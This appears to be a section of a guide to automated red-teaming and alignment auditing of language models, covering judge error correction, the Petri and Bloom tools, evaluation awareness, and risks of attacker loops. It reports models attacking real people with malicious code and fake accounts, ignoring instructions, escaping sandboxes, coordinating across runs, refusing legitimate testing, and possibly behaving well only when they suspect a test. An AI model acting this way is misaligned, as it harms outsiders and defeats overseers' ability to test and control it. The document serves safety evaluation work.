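A simple formula shows how a judge's errors change the result. Let *a* be the true success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Real successes make up a share *a* of all attempts, so they add TPR × *a* to the measured rate. Failures make up the remaining 1 − *a* and add FPR × (1 − *a*):

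```
measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)
```

With a true rate of 5%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, the measured rate is 0.045 + 0.095 = 14%. In a test with 1,000 attempts, the expected numbers are:

| | Counted as successes | Counted as failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Real failures | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

When 5% of attempts succeed, about two-thirds of the successes this judge reports are false, even though it is right 90% of the time, because there are nineteen times as many failures as successes for it to misjudge. When 50% succeed, its false positives and false negatives cancel out, and the measured rate is also 50%. A developer that cut the true rate from 50% to 5% would therefore see the measured rate fall only to 14%.

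Solving the formula for *a* gives the correction:

```
a = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)
  = (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10)
  = 0.05
```

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction based on these two rates, which the team estimates by having people label some of the replies. The confidence interval has to account for uncertainty from both the test and the labelling. Suppose the 14% comes from 1,000 independent attempts, and people labelled 100 real failures and 100 real successes. The corrected 5% would have a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points. If the team ignored the uncertainty from labelling, it would report a margin of only 2.7 points.

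The judge's error rates also depend on the target. Suppose two chatbots both have a true success rate of 5%, and the judge catches 90% of real successes for both. The first chatbot refuses at length and adds background information, so the judge wrongly counts 10% of its failures as successes. The second refuses briefly, and the judge wrongly counts only 4%. The measured rates are 14% and 8.3%, so the second chatbot looks much safer. Correcting both results with the first chatbot's error rates widens the gap, giving 5% for the first and an impossible −2% for the second. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against using one set of labelled examples for several models without a specific justification.

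Applying the pilot's error rates to AMT-X's lowest lenient result gives (97.6 − 36) / (95 − 36), or 104%. This is impossible, so the pilot's error rates may be wrong for the real test. The pilot may have been too small. It also measured errors on single replies, while each attempt in the real test could give the panel several replies to judge.

### How loops multiply false successes

Suppose a judge wrongly counts just 2% of harmless replies as successes. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success after *n* harmless replies is 1 − 0.98^*n*:

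| Harmless replies judged | Chance of at least one false success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |

Crescendomation's usual ten runs of ten turns can produce 100 replies for each goal. With this judge, a perfectly safe target would have an any-success rate of 87%. The judge becomes less likely to miss a success entirely as the number of harmful replies grows. If a target gives three harmful replies and the judge has a 90% chance of catching each, it misses all three only one time in a thousand. The more replies an attacker gets, the more the judge's errors tend to make the target look unsafe.

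In practice, the judge's errors are not independent. A target often gives similar replies to the same goal, and the judge is likely to score them alike, so false successes may be concentrated in a few goals. This would lower the any-success rate below 87%. An attacker that steers toward replies the judge overrates raises the rate.

A separate final judge helps a great deal if its errors differ from the first judge's. If each judge wrongly counts 2% of harmless replies as successes, and their errors are independent, the chance that both wrongly count at least one of the same 100 replies is about 4%. Checking the any-success rate by hand is also practical, because a test with 50 goals has at most 50 goals to confirm, and a person can stop reading replies for a goal after finding one real success.

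The team also has to measure the judge's errors in the same unit as the result. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies will wrongly flag about 18% of runs with ten harmless replies, if its errors are independent. If the team reports a share of runs, people should label whole runs, and the team should correct the result using the judge's error rates for runs.

### A statistical model of several judges

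The correction formula works for one judge that answers yes or no. Many tests instead have several judges, several targets and scores on a scale. For these, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Its core is a sum much like the one for evaluator bias, with the judge in the place of the tester:

```
tendency to score high = average
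                       + judge's leniency
                       + target's effect
                       + judge–target interaction
```

The model converts this tendency into the chance of each score, for instance from 1 to 10. It is Bayesian, so it starts from rough assumptions about the size of each effect, updates them with the data, and gives a range of plausible values for each. Researchers can use it to compare two targets and check their judges in a single analysis. A positive interaction may show, for example, that a judge favours replies from its own model family. Researchers can also add terms for reply length or individual questions, and estimate how much people differ as a group from language models.

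The framework can also help explain why judges disagree. In one example, human and automated judges agreed less often than chance would predict. Agreement was much higher after Dubois and colleagues adjusted for each judge's average strictness, so most of the disagreement had come from some judges being consistently stricter than others. A team can correct for a judge that is always too strict, but it needs a clearer rubric or more labels if verdicts are inconsistent. This distinction would be useful for a study like ADVERSA, where the judges disagreed mainly over how firm a refusal was.

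All the examples use simulated data, so they show what the method can detect but not how large these biases are in real red teaming. The method can estimate how far a language model's scores are from people's, but it can't determine which judge is right, so researchers have to decide whether to trust the people.

### A procedure for scoring a test

The team should write down what counts as success before the first attack, with examples of borderline cases. It has to decide whether partial or invented information counts, and whether a harmful reply at any turn is enough. If the target shows its reasoning, the team must decide whether harmful content in the reasoning counts. The financial-services panel, for instance, judges both the reasoning and the answer.

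A judge may not apply the written criteria it is given. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, ran Crescendo attacks with PyRIT and gave its judge written criteria for each goal. The verdicts did not always match their own definition of success, so they carried out by hand the five attacks they wanted to study. Trying the judge on a few dozen labelled replies before the main test can reveal such a mismatch.

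After the test, people should label a random sample of attempts for each combination of target and attacker, because both affect the kinds of borderline replies the judge receives. At least two people should label each sampled attempt independently, without knowing the judge's verdict or which target produced the reply. The sample has to include attempts the judge marked as failures as well as those it marked as successes, or the team can't find the successes it missed.

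When real successes are rare, a simple random sample may contain hardly any. The team can then sample the two groups separately. Suppose the judge counted 140 of 1,000 attempts as successes. People label 100 of those and find that 32 are real, then label 100 of the other 860 and find one missed success. The estimated true rate is:

```
0.14 × 32% + 0.86 × 1% ≈ 5.3%
```

This calculation doesn't require the TPR or the FPR. But the single missed success adds almost a full percentage point to the estimate, so a larger sample of apparent failures would make the estimate much steadier. To calculate the TPR and FPR from such a sample, a team must first weight each group by its real size.

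The published result should give the measured rate, the corrected rate with its confidence interval, the judge's error rates for each target, and the number of labels used to estimate those error rates. It should also state the success criterion and whether the attacker saw the final judge's verdicts. Close comparisons need particular care. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that even a modest remaining bias can make the wrong model look better. If two chatbots' corrected rates are 5% and 7%, each with a margin of several points, the team should report that the test did not establish a difference between them.

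## Auditing for misaligned behaviour, and targets that recognise a test

In the password test, the attacker asks for something and the target should refuse. Researchers can use the same loop to look for bad conduct that nobody asked for, such as deceiving a user, flattering them or overstepping instructions. They call this *auditing* for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what the model's developers or users want.

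Suppose the bank lets its chatbot make transfers, and a tester wants to know whether the chatbot lies about transfers that fail. The first model in the loop now has to supply a whole situation. It writes the bank's instructions to the chatbot, invents a transfer tool and plays a customer who wants to pay the rent. When the chatbot uses the tool, the first model returns a made-up error message. Then, as the customer, it asks whether the payment went through.

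The judge here has to read the whole transcript rather than search for one forbidden answer, because "Yes, it's paid" is a lie after an error message but correct after a confirmation. It also has to look for several kinds of misconduct, since the chatbot might be honest about the error but then take the money from the customer's savings without asking.

### Petri

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool, in October 2025. Its term for the attacker is the *auditor*. Instead of a goal, the auditor receives a *seed instruction*, which describes a situation or behaviour to explore. An audit has five steps:

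1. Researchers write the seed instructions in ordinary language.
2. For each one, the auditor makes a plan and sets up the scenario, including the target's standing instructions and any tools.
3. The auditor writes the user's messages and the result of every tool the target calls. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, much as Crescendomation does.
4. A judge scores the transcript on many scales, such as deception, sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise) and overall concern.
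5. Researchers read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

Anthropic's first study covered 14 models and 111 seed instructions. On an overall scale of misaligned behaviour from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best, at about 0.15, with GPT-5 just behind. The worst models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, scored between 0.42 and 0.44. All these models are now outdated. Anthropic was grading its own model, and it warned that Sonnet 4.5's frequent speculation about being tested complicated the comparison.

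The average score depends on how many of the seed instructions could provoke the behaviour at all, a number Anthropic later called largely arbitrary. Doubling the share of such seeds would probably worsen every model's score. The scores are therefore useful only for comparing models on the same seeds, and a score of 0.15 does not mean that the model misbehaved in 15% of conversations. A single transcript of serious misconduct is still informative, whatever the average.

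Petri also makes it easy to find what triggers a behaviour. In some scenarios, the target worked on a routine task as an agent in a fictional company, with evidence of wrongdoing deep in the company's files. Several models tried to report the company unprompted. The researchers changed one feature at a time. Removing the target's explicit freedom to act on its own usually reduced the behaviour most, and GPT-5's score fell from about 0.25 to under 0.05. Some models tried to report even harmless "wrongdoing", such as putting sugar in candy, so they may have been following a familiar kind of story instead of weighing the harm.

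### Later versions, and Bloom

In January 2026, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the library to 181 seed instructions. In the accompanying study, two auditors each ran every seed on every target, and three judges scored each transcript, which gave 1,086 scores per target. This makes the results less dependent on the bias of any one auditor or judge.

The current version, Petri 3.0, separates the auditor and target into components that researchers can change independently. Anthropic has handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people outside the company would accept its results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the tool as a collaboration with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

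Petri 3.0 also works with Bloom, another Anthropic tool, which tests a narrower range of behaviour in more depth. Bloom measures how often a single behaviour occurs and how severe it is (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). One agent studies the researcher's description of the behaviour, another writes scenarios to provoke it, a third plays the user and tools, and a judge scores the results. A team could use Petri to discover that the bank's chatbot lies about failed transfers, then Bloom to estimate how often. Because a model wrote the scenarios to provoke lying, the estimated rate could be far higher than the rate among the bank's customers.

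### What gives a scenario away

A target may recognise that a scenario is a test and behave differently because of it. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, examined whether four models could tell tests from real use. Petri 2.0 borrows their distinction between two sources of suspicion:

- The *environment* can be unconvincing. A simulated user may act implausibly, a tool may give inconsistent results, or an opportunity for misconduct may be too convenient.
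- The *task* can be suspicious even in a perfect simulation. Few real users give a chatbot unusual authority, secret information and contradictory goals all at once.

Better writing can fix the environment. The task is harder to change, because its suspicious elements often provoke the behaviour the researchers want to study.

The target model may also behave worse than in real use if it thinks the people in the scenario are fictional and so can't be hurt, or better if it recognises that its conduct is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of suspicion in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They used Petri to simulate 100 security exercises, each with a target the model was allowed to attack, and measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders.

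| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra's 32% might be lower in a real exercise, because the model usually took its surroundings to be fake. The low rates for the newer Claude models might instead understate the real ones, because those models recognised a test of alignment much more often than Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK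 AISI disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the improvement.

A target's belief that it is in a simulation is not a good reason to dismiss its misconduct. In July 2026, during a UK AISI security test with internet access, Mythos 5 targeted real people while describing them as simulated. When the researchers later asked it whether one of these people was real, it often gave weak reasons for doubt. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the person was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the target's reasoning mentions a simulation.

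### Measuring suspicion

The most direct way to check whether a target recognises a test is to search its written reasoning for remarks about one. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In the security exercises, Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, though differences between the tests may account for part of the gap. A model may also mention that a task could be a test without believing it, and then carry on as if the task were real.

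A target's written reasoning gives only a minimum estimate of how often it recognises a test, because it can recognise one without mentioning it. Researchers can also ask the target afterwards what the exercise was for. When asked this, Mythos 5 identified a test of alignment 45% of the time. But the question may prompt a suspicion that the target did not have during the exercise.

A third measure is the *realism win rate*. Researchers show a model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and ask which is more realistic. They repeat this with many pairs:

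```
realism win rate = pairs in which the audit looks more realistic / all pairs
```

If a model could not tell audit transcripts from real ones, the rate would be about 50%. Anthropic argues that such a model is less likely to be able to behave well in audits and badly in real use. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, had the target itself compare the transcripts. Ordinary Petri audits scored 14% with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the target, 10% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% with GPT-5.5. The researchers think this measure is closer to an upper limit on evaluation awareness, since a target that can pick out an audit when asked to compare may not notice one in the middle of a task.

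Developers can also examine a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses such a test from the Mythos 5.2 system card, the report Anthropic published with the model. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge found signs that the model privately treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. For three earlier Claude models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

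### Making scenarios more realistic

Petri 2.0 introduced two remedies. A classifier checks each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it and sends it back for rewriting if it looks implausible. Revised seed instructions add concrete names and background, and move opportunities for misconduct to later in the conversation. Together, these changes cut voiced suspicion in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. The classifier alone cut it by 37.2% and the new seeds alone by 21.7%.

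As a side effect of the changes, several targets took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Some appeared from the transcripts to have missed the opportunity among the mundane details. A falling misconduct score can therefore mean that the target never reached the situation the researchers wanted to test.

Dish, an add-on for Petri 3.0, replaces part of the simulation with real software. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains that the target runs inside a real coding tool, which supplies its standing instructions and tools, so the auditor doesn't have to invent them. On coding tasks, Dish raised the realism win rate from 9% to 21% with Sonnet 4.6, but only from 0.1% to 3% with GPT-5.5. It did not reduce voiced suspicion.

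Ahlqvist and colleagues also tested *critique refinement*, in which a copy of the target helps to revise the auditor's actions. At each turn, the auditor drafts four possible actions. The copy criticises anything in each draft that looks like a test, the auditor rewrites the draft, and the copy chooses the more realistic of the two versions. After two rounds, the copy compares the four results and the audit continues with the one it picks.

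| Target | Realism win rate, ordinary Petri | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The same model guided the rewriting and judged the final comparison, so part of the gain may come from fitting that model's idea of realism. This matters less here because the aim is to avoid that model's suspicion. Two other judges found that voiced suspicion also fell, though GPT-5.5 had voiced very little to begin with.

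The edits that made the audits more realistic also made them stray further from their seed instructions, especially with GPT-5.5. When the researchers instead used a similar amount of compute on longer audits with several branches, the worst branches contained more misconduct but were much less realistic. An auditor looking for as many failures as possible may still prefer the longer audits.

Another approach is to start from real conversations. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) takes recordings of ordinary coding sessions and has an auditor continue them for several turns. However, the continuation of a real conversation can be unrealistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues began audits with the first message from each of 50 real coding sessions, and the best single method still had a realism win rate below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

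### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a target goes through 1,000 independent audits without any misconduct. If it behaves the same way in real use, this result rules out misconduct rates above about 0.3% in similar situations, with 95% confidence. Now suppose that in 96% of the runs the target wrote that it might be in an alignment test. The remaining 40 runs rule out only rates above about 7%. Even that may be too optimistic, because the target may have suspected a test in some of those runs without writing it down, and their scenarios may have been the least tempting.

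A capable model might behave well only when it suspects a test. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) suggests that a model could do this to improve its chances of release or to avoid further training that would change it. There is some evidence that suspicion affects behaviour, though not that either motive is responsible. In the transcripts that Järviniemi and colleagues read, models that suspected an alignment test generally did not go through with the attack.

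One reply is that suspecting a test does no harm if the model acts the same way regardless. Anthropic asks Claude to do this in its constitution, which describes how the model should behave. Some models also mention simulations during real work, so a model that is careful whenever it suspects a test would be careful in some real situations too. Ahlqvist and colleagues add that current models rarely appear to game evaluations. But the low realism win rates show that many models can tell audits from real use when asked, so a model could in principle be careful only in audits.

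The best way to find out whether suspecting a test affects a particular model's behaviour is to vary its suspicion and see whether the behaviour changes. Comparing suspicious runs with unsuspicious ones would be misleading, since a blatant scenario may produce both more suspicion and more temptation. Critique refinement comes closer to such an experiment. As scenarios became more realistic, misconduct scores rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5.

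The increases do not prove that the first three models had been hiding anything, because the more realistic audits also made different requests. Sonnet 4.6, for instance, went along with harm more often when it was part of routine work than when the user announced it. An unrealistic audit can also make a model look worse as well as better. GPT-5.5's score fell largely because the more realistic audits no longer included the blunt situations that had provoked its most drastic actions.

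A clean audit is still useful evidence that a model does not misbehave readily in the situations tested, but it does not show how often the model will misbehave in real use. A team should report how often the target voiced suspicion, how realistic the audits were, and how many runs gave the target an opportunity for misconduct. If suspicion is too common, the team may have to set the result aside. Järviniemi and colleagues did this with GPT-6 Astra when they reconstructed the July incident, because the model recognised the simulation too often for them to trust its behaviour.

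## Risks of running and releasing attacker loops

An attacker loop can hurt people outside the test if a malicious user gets hold of it or if its target has live tools. A simulated audit can't do this, though it can mislead researchers. The loop's results can also cause harm, because the logs may contain dangerous text and a developer may release an unsafe product after seeing a low attack success rate.

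### Misuse

An attacker loop that lets a company test a chatbot without hiring experts also lets a malicious user with no expertise attack one. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) tested how little skill an attack takes. Their attackers were four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Each attacker received written instructions and a harmful request, then held ten-turn conversations with nine widely used target models without further help. The 70 requests covered seven areas, including cybercrime and weapons. Three language models scored the replies from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

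For 68 of the 70 requests (97%), at least one conversation earned the top score. That rate counts any success across 36 pairings of attacker and target, or up to 360 replies per request, so it is a poor guide to how often a single attempt works. Even in the area where the attackers did best, fewer than 8% of replies earned the top score. Results also varied widely by target, with DeepSeek-V3 giving a top-scoring reply to 63 of the requests and Claude 4 Sonnet to only two. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

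When the researchers sent the same requests directly, even the most vulnerable target gave a top-scoring reply to only three of them. That comparison doesn't account for the program's extra tries, but this hardly matters for misuse, because an unskilled user who runs the program gets those tries too.

Hagendorff and colleagues want developers to train models not to attack other models, as well as to resist attacks. Some models already refuse. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that Dreadnode's testing agent had sometimes declined to set up legitimate tests, and that the team therefore used Kimi 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as attacker and judge. A malicious user can switch models just as easily, so refusals will prevent little misuse unless nearly all capable models refuse. In the meantime, they hinder honest testers.

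Dheekonda responds to the worry about misuse mainly by arguing that the techniques are already public, so the greater danger is that defenders don't use them before attackers do. This is a good argument about the techniques, but it is weaker for programs that apply them automatically because, as Dheekonda accepts, assembling an attack used to require scripting skills and now takes less effort. Neither Dheekonda nor Hagendorff and colleagues measured how often people misuse such programs, so the size of the risk is still a matter of judgement.

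### Whether to release the program

Microsoft released Crescendomation publicly through PyRIT, while OpenAI has not released GPT‑Red. Both decisions are defensible because an attacker would get very different things from the two programs.

Russinovich and colleagues wanted developers to use Crescendomation to test and train their models, because the benchmarks of the time covered only single-message jailbreaks. A competent programmer could rebuild the program from the paper, and the attack also works by hand, so withholding the code would have done little more than slow attackers down.

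The case against release is that developers had no quick fix. Software companies usually try to publish a security flaw only once customers can install a patch. Russinovich and colleagues themselves warn that Crescendo is harder to detect and block than other jailbreaks, even after discovery, because each message looks harmless. Developers who learned of it could start working on a defence, but could not simply add a filter.

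GPT‑Red's skill comes from training that few other organisations could afford. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers GPT‑Red too dangerous to share, and that it discovered a class of attack the team had never seen. OpenAI also reports that GPT‑Red found working attacks against every earlier GPT‑5-series model and that its skill carries over to unfamiliar targets. Releasing it would give criminals an attacker that most of them could not have built, and products built on older models would be exposed the same day.

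Keeping the attacker model secret also has drawbacks, because outsiders can't check OpenAI's results and other developers can't test their own products against the strongest known attacker. OpenAI could reduce both problems without releasing the model, for example by running it against other companies' products with their consent, or by letting an independent institute do so.

A team can also release a loop without publishing the outputs it produced. Dreadnode published harmful outputs from Llama Scout word for word, including malicious code, and Dheekonda confirmed to Help Net Security that nobody had coordinated this with Meta, the model's developer. Dheekonda said the aim was to raise awareness and demonstrate the research. A success rate and a redacted example would have served that aim nearly as well, and notifying Meta first would only have delayed publication.

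### Tests that reach real people

The most serious warning about live tools comes from a test without an attacker loop. In July 2026, UK AISI was measuring how well AI agents could break into simulated computer networks. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

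AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, states that the institute ran one challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs out of 43 with Mythos 5. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic nevertheless regarded its model's behaviour as severe.

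UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, as it normally did in its cyber tests. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. The faulty prompt explains only part of the behaviour, because the agent sometimes went outside the test even when it had the instructions needed to succeed inside it.

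Models can also get internet access by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during tests built by an outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

#### Why instructions are not enough

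One possible fix is to tell the agent what is off limits, and Järviniemi and colleagues tested something close to this. They resumed the July run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, with simulated tools in place of the real ones. Before each attempt, they inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the summary of earlier work that the model was relying on. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

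Even with all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When the researchers asked it separately, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. They then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%). That is a large improvement, but the failure rate is still far too high when the targets are real people. The rule might work better in the opening instructions, where testers would normally put it, than in a summary.

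Practical barriers seem more dependable than a model's concern about harm. Järviniemi and colleagues looked at why models in the simulated exercises stopped before completing an attack. Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical barriers, such as being unable to create an account, rather than the harm they might do. These models might therefore attack more often where attacks are easier, so there is good reason to make attacks impossible.

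A short trial cannot replace isolation either. If each run with Mythos 5 had an independent 9-in-43 chance of going wrong, a three-run trial would have shown no problem about half the time.

#### Isolating an attacker loop

An ordinary attacker loop is much less dangerous than these tests, because the attacker only writes messages and the target only answers. The risk rises when either model has tools. If the bank uses a live transfer tool to test whether an attacker can talk its chatbot into an unauthorised transfer, each successful attack moves somebody's money. If the bank tests for prompt injection by planting text on a public web page, other people's AI agents may read the page too.

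The bank should instead test a copy of the chatbot with invented customers, a transfer tool that returns fake confirmations, and no internet access. But a capable target may notice the simulation and behave differently. UK AISI is trying to keep its tests somewhat realistic by allowing only the connections that each test needs and watching each test as it runs. It paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it was ready to resume most of its testing at the start of October.

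Runs also need isolation from one another. During the July test, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A run that starts with an empty conversation is still not independent if it shares a website, folder or account with earlier runs. This sharing is a safety problem, and it also violates the assumption of independence behind success probabilities calculated from repeated runs.

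The isolation itself needs testing. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes offline environments that the company built to train and evaluate its models. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the boundaries of these environments, and the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and pass messages between tasks that were meant to be separate. Few teams need defences at that level, but any team can check from inside the test environment that its outside connections are closed.

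### Harmful text in the logs

A single experiment can produce a large amount of dangerous text. Hagendorff and colleagues tested four attackers against nine targets on 70 requests, with ten turns per conversation, which gives 25,200 replies. In every area, at least 2.3% of replies earned the top score, which implies several hundred answers detailed enough for a layperson to use.

The attacker's messages are also sensitive, because anyone who obtains the log of a successful loop could train a new attacker on it, much as Zhang and colleagues trained HARM on human testers' conversations.

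A program spares people from writing attacks, but someone still has to read a sample of the results. Checking the highest-scoring replies first is efficient, but it means reviewers see little except the worst material. The precautions that Ganguli and colleagues took with their testers, such as warnings and a choice of topics, suit reviewers too. A reviewer who only has to confirm that a reply contains working instructions may not need to see every step.

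Logs can reach training data by accident if a provider trains on its customers' conversations or if a web crawler finds a published transcript. A later model could then learn the harmful answers. It could also learn the test, which would make its score meaningless. A team can reduce this risk by using accounts that the provider excludes from training and by putting the same unique string in every log file, so developers can search for it and filter the files out.

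Deleting the logs immediately would prevent leaks but also destroy evidence. Anthropic discovered one of its four incidents in August 2026, about seven months after it happened, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Without the old transcripts, nobody would have known about it.

A compromise is to keep full logs but let few people read them. For the investigation of the July incident, UK AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could see full transcripts, while a larger group worked with redacted versions. A team running an attacker loop could add a third level, giving everyone else only the scores, and set a date for deleting the full transcripts.

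### False assurance

A low success rate can mean that the target is strong or that the attacker is weak. Hagendorff and colleagues' four attackers pursued the same requests against the same nine targets:

| Attacker | Requests with at least one top-scoring reply |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 70 (90%) |
| Grok 3 Mini | 61 of 70 (87%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 of 70 (71%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 9 of 70 (13%) |

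Qwen3 235B often revealed its plans to the target, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Anyone who used it as the only attacker would have concluded that these nine targets were fairly safe. It was a large and fairly recent model at the time, so its failure would have been hard to predict from its specifications.

One precaution is to try the attacker on an older target with known weaknesses before the real test. If it fails there, a low success rate against the new target is not evidence that the new target is robust. Passing this check is not enough, because an attacker that breaks an old model may still be far too weak to test a new one.

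Training a target against a loop creates another kind of false assurance. OpenAI warns that models trained on a limited collection of attacks can quickly *overfit*, meaning they learn to resist the patterns in that collection but remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. A repetitive loop makes this worse, because its success rate can fall almost to zero while the target remains vulnerable to attacks the loop never tries.

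The usual answer is to train against more varied attacks. OpenAI built GPT‑Red partly for this purpose but still describes robustness as "far from solved". One reason to take this warning seriously is that GPT-5.6 failed much more often on attacks that OpenAI had held back from training.

A developer should therefore keep at least one attacker out of training and use it only for testing. The developer will eventually want to fix the failures this attacker finds, but once its transcripts have gone into training, its success rate no longer measures resistance to new attacks, and the next test needs a different attacker. Readers are also less likely to misread a result reported as "this attacker found no failures in ten runs per goal" than one reported as "the model is safe."

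### Too many findings

A loop can report failures faster than anyone can read them, and the most serious one may be near the bottom of the list. Help Net Security warns that a long list of critical findings, each tagged with the rule it breaks, is easy to mistake for security.

Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for tests that had reached the internet and found three incidents. The AI agent that selected those transcripts had missed a set containing a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

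This two-stage method is practical at almost any scale, but a serious case that the filter misses never reaches the careful reader. Finding the four known incidents again was a useful but small check on the filter. A team with no known cases can plant a few invented serious failures in the logs and see whether the method finds them.

Grouping similar findings saves the most time. Suppose a loop reports 240 apparent failures by the bank's chatbot. At five minutes each, reading them all takes 20 hours. If they fall into 12 groups with the same goal and a similar approach, reading three from each group takes three hours. But a group of trivial failures might include one in which the chatbot also revealed another customer's balance. The program should first pull out every case that involves money, personal data or an outside system, whatever its group or score.

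The volume of test traffic can also hide a real attack. Help Net Security points out that automated red teaming looks much like automated crime, and that tools for detecting it are still immature. If a test sets off hundreds of alarms in one afternoon, the bank's security staff may dismiss a real attack as part of the test. They should know the test's schedule and which accounts it uses, and treat any other alarm as real.

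### Before the first run

The bank should settle six things before it starts the loop:

| Condition | What it means for the bank's chatbot |
|---|---|
| Permission | Written consent from the chatbot's owner, and a check that the suppliers of all the models allow this use |
| Isolation | A copy with invented customers, a transfer tool that moves no money, and no unneeded connections |
| Spending limit | A maximum number of messages and a maximum cost, enforced outside the program as well as inside it |
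| Stop rules | A list of events that end the test automatically, and a named person who can end it at any time |
| Access to logs | A short list of people who may read full transcripts, and a date for deleting them |
| Disclosure plan | The names of those to notify about a serious finding, and how long to wait before publishing |

The bank's permission does not cover other companies whose services the chatbot can reach. In the July incident, GitHub, which hosted the software project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service.

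Spending is easy to underestimate. A loop with 50 goals and up to 200 messages per goal can send 10,000 messages. Each message requires a call to the attacker, the target and the judge, so the test can require 30,000 model calls. A spending limit on the provider's account still works if a bug disables the program's own limit.

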